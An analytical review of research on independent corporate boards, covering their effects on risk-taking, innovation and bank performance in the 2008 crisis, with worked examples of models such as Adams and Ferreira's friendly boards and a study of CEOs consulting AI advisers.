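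### What else changed after 2002

Jiraporn and Lee attribute the requirement that a majority of directors be independent to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it came from the stock exchanges' rules, and most companies had until 2004 to comply. A comparison that splits the years at 2002 will therefore include in its "after" period a time when many boards had not yet changed but the rest of the Act was already taking effect.

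*Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) lists several parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that could discourage risk-taking. The Act gave independent directors a larger role, increased the legal liability of directors and executives, and set new rules on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. A chief executive who fears prosecution may become more cautious regardless of who sits on the board.

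Bargeron and colleagues compared US companies with companies elsewhere and found that several measures of risk-taking fell significantly more in the United States. The size of the fall was related to a company's earlier board structure, among other characteristics. This suggests that boards contributed to the fall, but the same pattern could appear if greater liability mattered more at companies with certain kinds of board. *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, a published discussion of the study, praises the analysis as careful but advises caution because the question is so hard to answer.

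Comparing countries removes worldwide trends but not the effects of other events in the United States, including the scandals themselves. Litvak (2007), in *Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*, used a better comparison. Some foreign companies also have their shares traded in the United States, and the Act applies to some of these cross-listed companies but not others, depending on how their shares are traded. Litvak matched each one with a similar company from its own country that was not cross-listed. Measuring the gap between the two companies removes the effects of events in their home country. Comparing the gaps for companies under the Act with the gaps for cross-listed companies outside it then removes the effects that any American listing might have. But this design tests the whole Act, so it can't isolate the effect of independent directors.

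There is some evidence against one rival explanation, that the paperwork required by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act frightened managers away from risk. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* argues that earlier research could not separate the Act from other events of the time, and tests only its section on internal controls. Small companies that had to comply with Section 404 did not reduce investment or other risk-taking compared with companies that did not have to. Such rules are most burdensome for small companies relative to their size, so any effect of the paperwork should have appeared there. This slightly strengthens Jiraporn and Lee's case, but legal liability and the scandals remain possible causes.

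### One reform, many outcomes

Jiraporn and various co-authors have used the same reform to study other possible effects of independent directors. *The Effect on Dividend Payouts of Board Independence*, another CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, reports that companies that had to make their boards more independent raised their dividends relative to others, based on more than 20,000 observations from 1996 to 2014. The researchers take this as a sign that directors made managers pay out cash they might otherwise have wasted, although they found no effect on share repurchases, another way to return money to shareholders.

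*How do independent directors view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?* (Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues) found that companies subject to the rule cut their social responsibility activities. Chintrakarn and colleagues argue that managers overspend on these activities to protect themselves from risks specific to the company. *Customer concentration, managerial risk aversion, and independent directors* (Chatjuthamard, Kijkasiwat and colleagues, 2023) found that an independent majority raised customer concentration, a company's reliance on a few large buyers, by 12.98 to 32.43 percent. Losing one of those buyers can ruin a year's results, so cautious managers prefer many small ones. In this account, managers were taking too little risk and independent directors pushed them to take more.

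Jiraporn and Lee also co-wrote the customer study, which is difficult to square with their work on volatility. Both papers cover the same companies' response to the same rule, yet the managers were supposedly too reckless in one and too timid in the other. If social responsibility spending protects a company, cutting it should have made the share price more volatile. Higher dividends leave less cash to absorb a loss, which also points towards more risk.

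These findings can all be true. Managers may gamble on a large acquisition and also refuse to depend on one customer, and a good board would correct both mistakes. But then the theory no longer predicts whether independence will raise or lower any particular kind of risk. Whatever the result, a researcher can say that directors moved the company closer to what shareholders want. Testing that claim would require measuring what shareholders wanted before looking at what the company did.

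Using one reform to study many outcomes also increases the chance of a false result. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes that the rule did not affect, each at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. That figure is only a rough guide, because the outcomes studied here are related and nobody knows how many unsuccessful tests went unpublished. Researchers also keep adding outcomes. For example, Jiraporn, Uyar and colleagues (2021) used the reform to study asset redeployability, which is how easily other companies could use a company's assets.

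Even a randomised experiment can have this problem. From 2005 to 2007, the SEC lifted restrictions on short-selling, or betting that a share price will fall, for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000 index. Researchers have attributed many indirect effects to that trial, mostly without checking how it could have caused them. The American board reform is a weaker experiment because the companies it affected were not chosen at random.

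### Outsiders who know too little

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) also studied companies that had to add outside directors under the new rules. Adding them improved performance when outsiders could easily learn about the company, but worsened it when information was hard to get.

This is plausible because an outsider can learn a lot about a supermarket chain by visiting its shops and reading its accounts, while a company developing an unproven drug is much harder to judge from a few meetings a year. An informed director can stop managers from wasting money, but a poorly informed one may push them into a bad project or out of a good one. An average across all companies would then hide both effects. If half the companies gained 4 percent and half lost 4 percent, a study would find that directors made no difference on average.

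Companies can also change how much outsiders know. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay examine the same regulations and suggest that companies adjust their openness to suit the information their board needs. The difficulty of getting information about a company, which Duchin and colleagues measured, may therefore fall after new directors arrive.

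Atanasov and Black (2021) raised a more basic problem in *The Trouble with Instruments*. They re-examined three apparently strong papers that use a legal change as an instrument, including Duchin and colleagues' study. An instrument is something outside a company's control that changes its board and affects the outcome only through that change. Here, researchers use a company's exposure to the rule to predict how much more independent its board became, then relate only the predicted change to performance.

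Atanasov and Black first made the companies that had to change comparable in recorded characteristics to those that didn't, and dropped companies with no counterpart in the other group. The instrument then stopped working in all three papers. For Duchin and colleagues, exposure to the rule no longer reliably predicted a larger increase in outside directors among similar companies, which left no experiment to analyse. In all three papers, the groups were also following different trends before the legal change, either in the outcome or in important characteristics.

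The critique has limits. Dropping companies makes any estimate less precise, so the rule may still have had an effect on boards that was too small to detect. Duchin and colleagues answered an early draft in a 2015 comment, which Atanasov and Black cite in the published version. Jiraporn and Lee used difference-in-differences rather than an instrument, so the critique does not directly refute their findings. But they relied on the same rule and a similar division of companies, and their method depends just as much on parallel trends. In an earlier survey, *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, Atanasov and Black (2015) judged that only a small minority of corporate governance papers had a convincing way to establish cause.

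### A larger change in South Korea

South Korea provides a sharper natural experiment. In 1999, after the East Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, it adopted rules that applied only to companies with assets of more than 2 trillion won, then about $2 billion. At least half of these companies' directors had to be outsiders. The companies also needed a nominating committee with at least half outsiders, and an audit committee with an outside chair and at least two-thirds outsiders (Black, Kim and Nasev, 2020).

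Almost no Korean company had any of these arrangements beforehand, so a large company might have gone from no outside directors to half the board, whereas the average American company affected by the 2003 rules needed about one more. Researchers can also compare companies just above and just below the size threshold. A company with assets of 2.1 trillion won is probably much like one with 1.9 trillion, so they can worry less about why some had independent boards and others did not.

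Black and colleagues found evidence of better disclosure after the reform, and they cite earlier research that found it strongly affected the market value of the companies it covered. This is stronger evidence than anything from the United States that a board reform can change a company. It does not show that outside directors reduce risk, because a company's value can rise when investors expect honest accounts or less self-dealing, even if the business is just as risky. The rules introduced audit committees and outside directors together, so the Korean evidence can't separate their effects.

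Together, these designs suggest that risk-taking at US companies fell more after 2002 than it did abroad, and that it may have fallen somewhat further where boards had to become more independent. Jiraporn and Lee's estimate of a quarter is probably much too high, because it combines the effect of a small change in boards with the effects of a calmer market and the other reforms. Some of the reduction may have come from companies abandoning useful risks, including research that would have led to patents. The evidence also doesn't settle whether managers of ordinary companies are generally too reckless or too cautious, so a reformer can't use it to predict whether more independent directors would make a particular company take more risk or less.

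## Close monitoring by directors and its cost to innovation

If independent directors did make American companies less volatile after 2002, they may have done so partly by reducing research. Close monitoring could discourage research because a chief executive who fears her directors may tell them less, which makes their advice worse. She may also avoid projects that are worth trying but will probably fail.

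### What the chief executive tells the board

Outside directors can use what the chief executive tells them either to advise her or to overrule her. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model her choice in four steps:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is, I, from 0 to 1. Independent directors find it easier to oppose the chief executive because their careers don't depend on her.
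2. The chief executive learns which group of projects is worth considering and decides whether to tell the directors. They have time to investigate only one group, so without her help they learn nothing useful.
3. The directors investigate and decide how hard to monitor. Their effort sets π, the chance that they take the decision away from her.
4. If they take control, they choose the project that is best for shareholders. Otherwise she chooses, after hearing their advice.

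Adams and Ferreira's 2005 working paper of the same title gives the algebra. The best project is a number ε, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and shareholders lose (y − ε)² if the company picks y. The chief executive prefers a project that is g lower than the best one, and she values being in control at b. Directors then choose

π = I·(σ² + g²) if she has told them what she knows

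π = I·g² if she has not

Here σ² is the uncertainty the CEO would still have after informed directors advised her. Some uncertainty always remains because directors know she will adjust their advice to suit her own preferences, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Informed directors monitor more closely because they gain more from taking control than uninformed directors, who could correct only her bias.

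She tells them what she knows if

(1/12 − σ²) + I·σ²·(σ² − b) ≥ 0

The first bracket is the value of better advice, since 1/12 is the variance she faces without advice. I·σ² is the extra chance that informed directors will overrule her. Losing control leaves her worse off by b, minus a small gain because informed directors choose well.

Suppose g is 1/12 and b is 4. Informed directors can credibly tell the CEO only whether the best project is above or below one third, which reduces the variance from 1/12 to 1/36. They also take control five times as often as uninformed directors would. The CEO will share her information as long as board independence, I, is no more than about 0.5. At that level, shareholders lose 0.034 on average, assuming the directors have no other source of information. If the board is fully independent, she withholds her information and shareholders lose 0.090.

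The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In this example, even a fully independent and informed board overrules the CEO less than 4 percent of the time. She would therefore keep quiet only if she valued control more than 36 times as much as the board's advice.

In the model, shareholders prefer a friendly board when the chief executive cares moderately about control. If she cares little, she will share information with any board, so they can choose a fully independent one. If she cares a great deal, they may have to give up so much monitoring to get her to share information that they prefer an independent board that knows less. Hermalin and Weisbach explained weak boards by the chief executive's bargaining power, but in this model shareholders may choose a weak board themselves, so having few independent directors doesn't necessarily mean that she has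 captured the board.

Directors could try to punish the CEO for withholding information, but they often don't know what to ask for. Another solution is to separate advising from monitoring, as two-tier boards do, so that the CEO can seek advice without informing the people who monitor her. Committees do this to some extent. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015), in *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity*, found that committees' share of US board activity rose from 36 to 47 percent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Directors therefore did more of their work without executives present, and the change did not appear to increase companies' value.

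### A private adviser for the chief executive

A chief executive who can get good advice elsewhere has less reason to confide in her directors. The working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025, revised August 2026) models what happens when she can privately consult an AI system.

In their model, the chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. If she can't, the board can do it for her with probability 1 − η, where η is the chance that the distraction from its other duties costs as much as the deal is worth. But asking for help suggests that she lacks ability. With probability π the board is tough and replaces her, and she loses a job worth B. If w is her bonus for success, she asks for help only if

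(1 − η)·w + (1 − π)·B ≥ B

An AI system that can solve a share κ of the problems she can't solve gives her an alternative that does not reveal her difficulty. The condition becomes

(1 − η)·w + (1 − π)·B ≥ κ·w + B

and the toughest board she will still consult is π = (1 − η − κ)·w/B. The table applies their formulas to the values they use in their charts (η = 0.4, B = 0.048 and a cost of 0.02 to the chief executive for finding a deal).

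| | No AI | AI solves 20% of the problems she can't | AI also makes her 50% more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Chance that the board is tough | 50% | 28% | 23% |

The company makes its board friendlier so that the CEO will keep asking for help. Her job is then safer, so the company can pay her less. An AI system that improves her own skills has a similar effect, because a smaller bonus is then enough to make her look for deals. But a smaller bonus also makes the board's help less valuable to her.

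AI with greater skill raises the company's value despite the weaker monitoring, but AI with greater ability to solve problems independently lowers it, because the chief executive still takes her hard problems to the board and the AI system only strengthens her position. Giving directors AI tools helps if the tools make them better advisers, but monitoring recovers fully only if their advice improves enough relative to what the AI system can offer the chief executive.

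Ferreira and Li have not yet tested these predictions on real boards, but they cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people with access to an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know" and were right less often. Their model assumes that directors give better advice than the AI system. If they don't, the chief executive stops asking them, and making the board friendlier won't change that. If replacing a weak chief executive is valuable enough, the best board is still fully independent.

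Listing rules would also limit the response, because they require most US listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A company could still choose directors who pass the formal tests but are reluctant to dismiss anyone. The board would then monitor less closely, though its recorded independence would stay the same.

### Boards that spend their time on oversight

Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, looked for this trade-off among American companies in the S&P 1500 from 1998 to 2006. They call a board monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sit on at least two of the audit, pay and nominations committees.

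This measures how directors divide their time, not how many of them are independent. Suppose a company has three committees, each made up of three independent directors. If the board has four independent directors, at least three must serve on two or more committees, so the board is monitoring-intensive. If it has eight, only one needs to serve on two committees. Adding independent directors can therefore make a board less monitoring-intensive.

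These boards were better at oversight. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, and they awarded less excess pay, meaning pay above what would be expected given the company's circumstances. Their companies' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. But the companies made worse acquisitions and, according to Faleye and colleagues' summary of the study, took longer to complete them. They also invested less in research and development and produced lower-quality patents.

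An earlier draft, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg* (2009), reports that when companies with such boards announced an acquisition, their stock returns were 1.5 percentage points lower than those of other buyers. Intensive board monitoring was also associated with a lower Tobin's q, roughly the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. The difference was 2.03 points at companies that needed little strategic advice and 12.23 points at complex companies that needed more.

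The larger loss at complex companies fits the theory, because bad advice should do the most damage there. Selection could still explain part of the loss, since a struggling company may have both a low value and busy committees. Faleye and colleagues adjusted for this problem, but no outside rule determined which directors sat on several committees.

They suggest that intense monitoring makes a chief executive doubt that the board will support her if an experiment fails. Suppose she can choose between a routine project certain to earn $10 million and an experimental one with a 15 percent chance of earning $100 million and an 85 percent chance of earning nothing. The experiment is worth $5 million more on average. If she receives 1 percent of the earnings and would lose $1 million if dismissed, she will choose the experiment only if the chance of dismissal after failure is below about 6 percent.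 The chance can easily be higher than that if the board dismisses people for poor results, especially if it can't distinguish a sensible experiment from a foolish one.

Close monitoring may limit gains as well as losses. Goranova, Priem and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Dark Side' to Monitoring*, studied acquisitions from 1997 to 2006 and found that closer monitoring by boards and large shareholders was associated with smaller losses but also smaller gains. Both effects make results less extreme, but shareholders benefit only from the smaller losses.

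### More patents in familiar fields

Research on innovation often distinguishes exploration, which means searching for ideas in unfamiliar fields, from exploitation, which means refining what a company already knows. Exploration fails more often but occasionally produces something very valuable.

Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, used the American board reforms to study companies that moved to independent boards. The companies applied for more patents, made more claims in them (each claim defines something the patent protects), and received more citations from later patents. But they concentrated on technologies more familiar to them and more crowded with other inventors. The extra citations went mainly to patents in the middle of the citation distribution. The number of patents with no citations and the number with very many did not change significantly.

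Suppose a company used to produce 100 patents a year, of which 20 were never cited, 75 were moderately cited and 5 were breakthroughs. With an independent board it might produce 120, with all 20 of the additional patents moderately cited. Breakthroughs would fall from 5 percent of its patents to about 4 percent, but there would still be 5 a year. On this evidence, independent directors changed the mix of research without reducing the number of breakthroughs.

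Directors may favour familiar technologies because they can judge them more easily. A chief executive may also patent inventions she would once have kept secret, so that she has visible results to show a sceptical board. The number of patents could then rise without any increase in invention. The study relies on the same reforms as much of the research on volatility, so other changes after 2002 could have affected its results.

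### Why the studies disagree

Faleye and colleagues associate closer monitoring with less innovation, while Balsmeier and colleagues find that independent boards led to more patents and citations. The findings differ partly because the first study measured directors' workload and the second measured the board's make-up. A company can have a majority of independent directors without putting most of them on several committees.

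The measures of innovation also differ. If the company with 100 patents had received 1,000 citations in total, and its 20 extra patents brought in 6 each, its total would rise to 1,120 while its average per patent fell from 10 to 9.3. Innovation would appear to rise if measured by total citations, but fall if measured by the quality of the typical patent.

Lu and Wang (2018) consider managers' caution in *Managerial conservatism, board independence and corporate innovation*. If the caution that Gormley and Matsa found extends to research, directors who serve shareholders should push for more research. But the same directors could make managers more cautious by threatening to dismiss them if their projects fail. The result therefore depends on whether directors judge managers by their decisions or by the outcomes.

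The effect of closer monitoring may also depend on how closely the board already monitors managers. *Too much of a good thing* (2016) argues that research spending rises with board monitoring up to a point and then falls. Some monitoring could stop an idle manager from neglecting research, but a great deal could scare an ambitious manager away from it. If so, studies of lightly and heavily monitored companies could both be right even though they would find opposite effects.

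*The bright side of co‐opted boards* examines directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office, and its results seem to favour friendly boards. At a typical company, one more such director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year, mainly because of those who counted as independent. This fits Adams and Ferreira's theory, because these directors may owe the chief executive some loyalty even though they pass the formal tests of independence. However, a chief executive whose research succeeds is likely to keep her job for longer, which gives more of these directors time to join, so successful research could produce friendly boards rather than result from them.

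### Calmer returns, less exploration and danger to outsiders

When directors make a company more cautious, its share price may become steadier, it may try fewer new things, or it may become less dangerous to other people, but these changes need not occur together. A company that divides its research budget equally among a hundred independent long shots has a tenth of the volatility of one that spends it all on a single project with the same odds, though both may be exploring equally unfamiliar fields. A company that explores nothing can still have volatile shares if it has borrowed heavily.

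Steadier returns and less exploration don't in themselves make outsiders safer. Imagine a chemical company that can either search for a new product or expand production of an old one. The search is equally likely to earn nothing or $60 million, and it can't hurt anyone. The expansion will earn $24 to $26 million a year, but each year it has a 1 percent chance of causing an explosion that does $2 billion of damage beyond what the company could pay. Expansion is the familiar choice, and its earnings will probably look far steadier, because there is about a 90 percent chance of no explosion in ten years. But it exposes the neighbours to an average of $20 million a year in uncompensated damage.

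Exploration could equally be the dangerous choice, for instance if it involved an untested explosive. The danger depends on the field, and it also matters who bears the losses, but patent citations and a company's volatility measure neither. If the familiar field is dangerous, as some people believe advanced AI is, directors who encourage more work in it could increase the danger while reducing exploration.

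Better oversight could still help outsiders, because the more reliable accounts that Faleye and colleagues found may let lenders and regulators notice financial trouble sooner. But a chief executive has a reason not to tell directors about a hazard if she expects them to stop the project. Adams and Ferreira also find that a board gives her worse advice when its aims are further from hers, so she would have less to gain by confiding in directors whose job was to protect outsiders. Such directors would need a way to learn about hazards without relying on her, such as staff who report to them directly.

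## Board independence at banks in the 2008 crisis

Directors who serve shareholders have more reason to welcome risk at a bank than at most other companies, because creditors and taxpayers bear much of the loss if the bank fails. Yet many official accounts of the 2007–2008 crisis blamed boards for being too weak. Grant Kirkpatrick, in a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), pointed to "failures and weaknesses in corporate governance arrangements". Beltratti and Stulz, in slides titled *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, quote a similar verdict from Phil Angelides, who chaired the US commission of inquiry. In Britain, the Walker Review (2009) recommended that outside directors spend more time on the job and challenge executives more.

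*Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009) found that banks whose boards met the usual standards of good governance lost more than other banks. If weak boards were to blame for the losses, these banks should have lost less.

### Shareholder-friendly boards and crisis losses

Beltratti and Stulz studied 98 deposit-taking banks in 20 countries, each with assets of more than $50 billion at the end of 2006. The banks' shares lost 54 percent on average between July 2007 and December 2008. The worst-performing quarter lost 87 percent and the best-performing quarter 17 percent. In 2006, the banks that later did worst returned 33 percent, and those that later did best only 8 percent. Beltratti and Stulz conclude that investors in 2006 rewarded banks for activities such as packaging loans into securities without seeing how dangerous those activities were.

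The data on boards come from RiskMetrics, a firm that rated companies' governance for investors. The board index covers 25 items, including the board's independence, committee make-up, size, openness and working practices. A higher score means the board is more favourable to shareholders, and the banks scored between 6 and 21. Independence is only part of the index, so two banks with the same share of independent directors could have very different scores.

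The quarter of banks with the worst returns scored 13.8 on average, and the quarter with the best returns scored 10.8. Among banks in the same country, each extra point on the score was associated with a return about 5 percentage points lower. At that rate, the three-point difference in scores would account for about 15 of the 71 percentage points between the two groups' returns. When Beltratti and Stulz controlled for each country's regulation and institutions instead of comparing banks within countries, the estimate fell to about 3 percentage points but was still statistically significant.

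Beltratti and Stulz suggest that shareholder-friendly boards pushed banks towards risks that looked profitable and turned out badly. But a board could also lower returns by making its bank raise capital, which protects the bank at its shareholders' expense. Beltratti and Stulz suspect that this is why banks under more powerful supervisors also did worse: the supervisors made them raise capital.

Data on new capital and writedowns, which are reductions in the recorded value of bad assets, help separate the two explanations. Among the 41 banks with these data, those with higher board scores had larger writedowns but did not raise detectably more capital than other banks with similar writedowns. This is weak support for the view that their boards had taken more risk, because the sample was small and directors who insist on honest accounts may also report larger writedowns.

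*The credit crisis around the globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) repeated the comparison with a larger sample of 164 banks in 31 countries. Banks with shareholder-friendly boards again performed worse. These banks also cut their lending more during the crisis, which could have hurt borrowers even if it made the banks safer.

The later article's abstract also reports that banks with shareholder-friendly boards "were not less risky" before the crisis. In his slides on the research, Stulz writes that these banks had a lower distance to default in 2006, meaning they were closer to failure. He adds that there is no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

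This is the most direct evidence that shareholder-friendly boards were associated with more risk, but it does not explain the losses that followed. The banks that came through the crisis best also had a lower distance to default in 2006 and higher firm-specific share-price volatility, so by these measures they had looked riskier than the banks that collapsed.

The way distance to default was calculated helps to explain this. In their earlier slides, Beltratti and Stulz used the Z-score, which is a bank's equity plus its average earnings, both as a percentage of assets, divided by the standard deviation of those earnings. Suppose bank A has equity of 5 percent, average earnings of 1 percent a year and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Its score is 20. Bank B has equity of 8 percent and the same average earnings, but a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so its score is only 15.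 If a crisis then costs each bank 6 percent of its assets, A is insolvent and B still has a quarter of its equity. A scored higher because its earnings had been steady in good years. The banks that did best in the crisis had started with more capital.

### Independent boards and new equity

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, studied independence itself at 296 financial firms (177 banks, 100 insurers and 19 brokerages) in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. They measured returns from January 2007 to September 2008, ending just before governments began the largest bailouts.

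The study counted every non-executive director as independent. This definition is much looser than the American listing rules because it includes former executives and people who do business with the firm. On average, 82 percent of directors were independent, and 85 percent in the United States. Most American boards were close to that average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, or about one seat on a board of twelve. The study therefore mostly compares boards whose outside majorities were all large and differed only slightly in size.

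Firms with a larger share of independent directors had worse returns during the crisis. Erkens and colleagues estimate that returns were 4 percentage points lower when that share was 10 percentage points higher, after adjusting for size, debt, industry, country, ownership and returns in 2006. The average return in the sample was -29 percent.

Erkens and colleagues then tested whether independent directors had encouraged more risk before the crisis. They measured risk by the volatility of weekly share returns from 2004 to 2006 and by the expected default frequency at the end of 2006, which is the chance of default within a year as estimated by a commercial version of Merton's model. Neither measure had a detectable relationship with board independence. Firms with more institutional shareholders, such as mutual funds and pension funds, had higher risk on both measures and also had worse returns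 in the crisis.

Failing to detect a relationship doesn't prove that there was none. The estimate for default risk is imprecise. It is consistent with a chance of default anywhere from about 14 percent lower to 28 percent higher at a bank whose board is ten points more independent. Volatility and default models may also not have captured the danger in mortgage securities, which most investors missed. But the result doesn't support the claim that independent boards took more risk.

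Erkens and colleagues found a different explanation in the equity that firms raised during the crisis. Fifty-seven firms sold new equity, worth about 2 percent of their assets on average, and firms with more independent boards raised more. Such sales can transfer wealth from shareholders to creditors.

Suppose a bank owes $100, and its assets will turn out to be worth either $130 or $80, with equal odds. The shareholders will get $30 or nothing, so their stake is worth $15. The creditors will get $100 or $80, so their claim is worth $90. The bank now sells $10 of new shares and keeps the cash:

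| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Assets in the good case | $130 | $140 |
| Assets in the bad case | $80 | $90 |
| Average value of all the shares | $15 | $20 |
| Value of the old shareholders' part | $15 | $10 |
| Average value of the creditors' claim | $90 | $95 |

The new investors need half of the shares to get their $10 back on average. The old shareholders lose $5 and the creditors gain $5. If the government would have covered the creditors' losses, taxpayers gain instead.

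Market prices moved in the same direction as in this example. In the three days around a share offering, the firm's stock fell by about 2.3 percent relative to a world index. The annual price of insurance against the firm's default also fell, by about 0.04 percentage points. An offering can reveal that a firm expects more losses, which would raise the price of that insurance, so the fall suggests lenders thought the new capital outweighed the bad news.

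Erkens and colleagues also repeated their main comparison without the 57 firms that raised equity. The relationship between independence and returns became statistically indistinguishable from zero, as we would expect if the share sales had caused it. New equity also seems to have helped firms survive. Erkens and colleagues matched each firm that raised equity with one that had similar returns up to that point but raised none. About 2 percent of the firms that raised equity disappeared from the stock exchange during the crisis, compared with 11 percent of the matched firms. The two groups' later returns were similar.

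The explanation is broadly persuasive, but there are two reasons for caution. Dropping the 57 firms made the estimate less precise, and its margin of error still includes the original figure of 4 points. Those firms may also have been in unusual trouble, in which case removing them would weaken the relationship regardless of its cause.

A price fall of 2.3 percent is also too small to explain a 4-point difference in returns. Even if ten points more independence took a firm from no chance of selling shares to certainty, the fall would explain little more than half of the difference. Investors may have lowered the price earlier, when they began to expect an offering. If they didn't, something else must account for the rest.

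Independent directors may also have made firms admit losses sooner. Firms with more independent boards had larger writedowns, which reduced their capital, so they had more to replace. But board independence was still associated with raising more equity after Erkens and colleagues adjusted for writedowns. Beltratti and Stulz, in contrast, detected no relationship between the board index and new capital at 41 banks once they included writedowns. The smaller sample might explain the difference, or independent directors may behave differently from boards that score well on shareholder rights.

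### Evidence from other banks

Fernandes, Farinha and colleagues, in *Supervisory Boards, Financial Crisis and Bank Performance*, found a similar pattern in the returns of 72 listed banks from 17 European countries. Banks with more independent boards did worse in the crisis, as did banks whose directors sat on many other boards. They expected independence to hurt because outsiders may not understand a bank's business well enough. Erkens and colleagues gave a quite different explanation.

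They also combined several board characteristics into an index of governance quality, and banks that scored higher on it did better. Beltratti and Stulz found the opposite with their index. The two indexes use different criteria, so a claim that "good governance" helped or hurt banks means little without the criteria used.

Yeh, Chung and Liu, in *Committee Independence and Financial Institution Performance during the 2007–08 Credit Crunch*, studied committees instead of whole boards at the 20 largest financial institutions in each G8 country. Institutions with more independent directors on their audit and risk committees performed better in the crisis. Independence on the pay and nominations committees made no such difference. The relationship was stronger at institutions that had taken a lot of risk. Those institutions had done well in 2005 and 2006 and badly afterwards.

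These results are compatible with those of Erkens and colleagues, because a board with several executives can still have an audit committee made up entirely of outsiders. But Yeh and colleagues tested four committees and then looked for differences by legal system and by risk, so some of their findings may be due to chance.

Researchers who measured risk before the crisis usually found less of it at banks with more independent directors. Pathan (2009) studied large US bank holding companies from 1997 to 2004 and, according to Yeh and colleagues, found that those with more independent boards took less risk, perhaps because independent directors try to balance the interests of shareholders against those of others. Minton and colleagues also found lower total risk at US institutions with more independent boards.

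Bailouts are harder to interpret. Renée Adams, in *Governance and the Financial Crisis* (2009), found that US banks that received money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) had more independent boards than other banks. Minton and colleagues found the same. According to Fernandes and colleagues, Adams suggested that independent directors were less likely to understand the securities their banks were creating. But directors who wanted more capital might have accepted it from the government for the same reason they raised it from investors.

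In *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures*, Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch (2012) compared 249 US commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2010 with 4,021 that did not. In their slides for the paper, they call default the "ultimate risk" and argue that it may reveal more than Z-scores or stock returns. Default is also closer to what matters to depositors and taxpayers.

Banks were much less likely to fail if their outside directors owned a lot of shares. In theory, shareholders want banks to gamble, but an outside director with much of her wealth in one small bank has reason to be careful. She may also have bought or kept the shares because she knew the bank was sound. The finding comes from a draft, and the 2016 journal article by Berger and his co-authors emphasizes shares held by managers below the chief executive. The finding also concerns how much directors own, not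 how many of them are independent.

| Study | Sample | Board measure | Outcome | Result for banks that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beltratti and Stulz, 2009 | 98 large banks, 20 countries | Shareholder-friendliness | Crisis returns | Worse |
| Beltratti and Stulz, 2012 | 164 large banks, 31 countries | Shareholder-friendliness | Crisis returns | Worse |
| | | | Risk in 2006 | Not lower; closer to default |
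| Erkens and colleagues | 296 financial firms, 30 countries | Share of non-executives | Crisis returns | Worse |
| | | | Risk before the crisis | No detectable difference |
| | | | Equity raised in the crisis | More |
| Fernandes and colleagues | 72 European banks | Board independence | Crisis returns | Worse |
| Yeh and colleagues | 20 largest institutions in each G8 country | Independence of audit and risk committees | Crisis performance | Better |
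| Pathan | Large US bank holding companies | Board independence | Risk, 1997–2004 | Lower |
| Minton and colleagues | US financial institutions | Board independence | Total risk before the crisis | Lower |
| | | | Crisis returns | No consistent difference |
| | | | TARP money | More likely |
| Adams | US banks | Board independence | TARP money | More likely |
| Berger and colleagues, draft | 4,270 US commercial banks | Outside directors' shareholdings | Failure | Less likely |

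### How worse returns became "more risk"

None of the studies in the table found that banks with independent boards took more risk before 2008, though people sometimes cite this research as proof that they did. That claim combines two mistakes.

A bank's losses in the crisis do not necessarily show how much risk it had taken. Erkens and colleagues considered whether independent directors had encouraged risk-taking, but their tests did not support that explanation. Beltratti and Stulz did favour it in 2009, when their evidence consisted mainly of returns and a small sample of writedowns. Their later summary, *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, is more cautious. It says that either the conventional view of good governance is wrong, or banks that took risks the market rewarded suffered when those risks went bad.

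Popular accounts were less cautious. *The Limits of Good Governance in the Great Recession*, published in strategy+business, states in its subtitle that "prudent" banks "couldn't resist subprime investments". But Beltratti and Stulz had written in 2009 that they could not find out from public sources how much each bank had invested in subprime loans. Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* stays closer to the evidence because it describes a shareholder-friendly board as a liability during the crisis, which is a claim about returns.

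The other mistake is to treat "shareholder-friendly" and "independent" as the same thing. A board can score well on Beltratti and Stulz's index for its size or openness as well as its independence, and their results don't show which items mattered. The two measures are easy to confuse because Beltratti and Stulz cite Adams's finding about independence as consistent with theirs. But a reader who merges them could conclude that banks with more independent directors had a lower distance to default, which neither study found.

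Firms with more independent boards had larger writedowns. This may be because they took more risk that the usual measures failed to detect, but it could equally be because independent directors admitted losses sooner. The available data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The claim about risk is better supported for shareholder-friendly boards. Banks with such boards were closer to default in 2006 and, at least in a small sample, later had larger writedowns. *Corporate governance and bank capitalization strategies* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2015) found a related pattern in an international sample from 2003 to 2011. Banks held less capital if they had a separate chair and chief executive, a board of medium size and no defences against takeovers. Anginer and colleagues think such banks were shifting risk onto the government's safety net. The paper's definition of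 shareholder-friendly governance does not include the share of independent directors.

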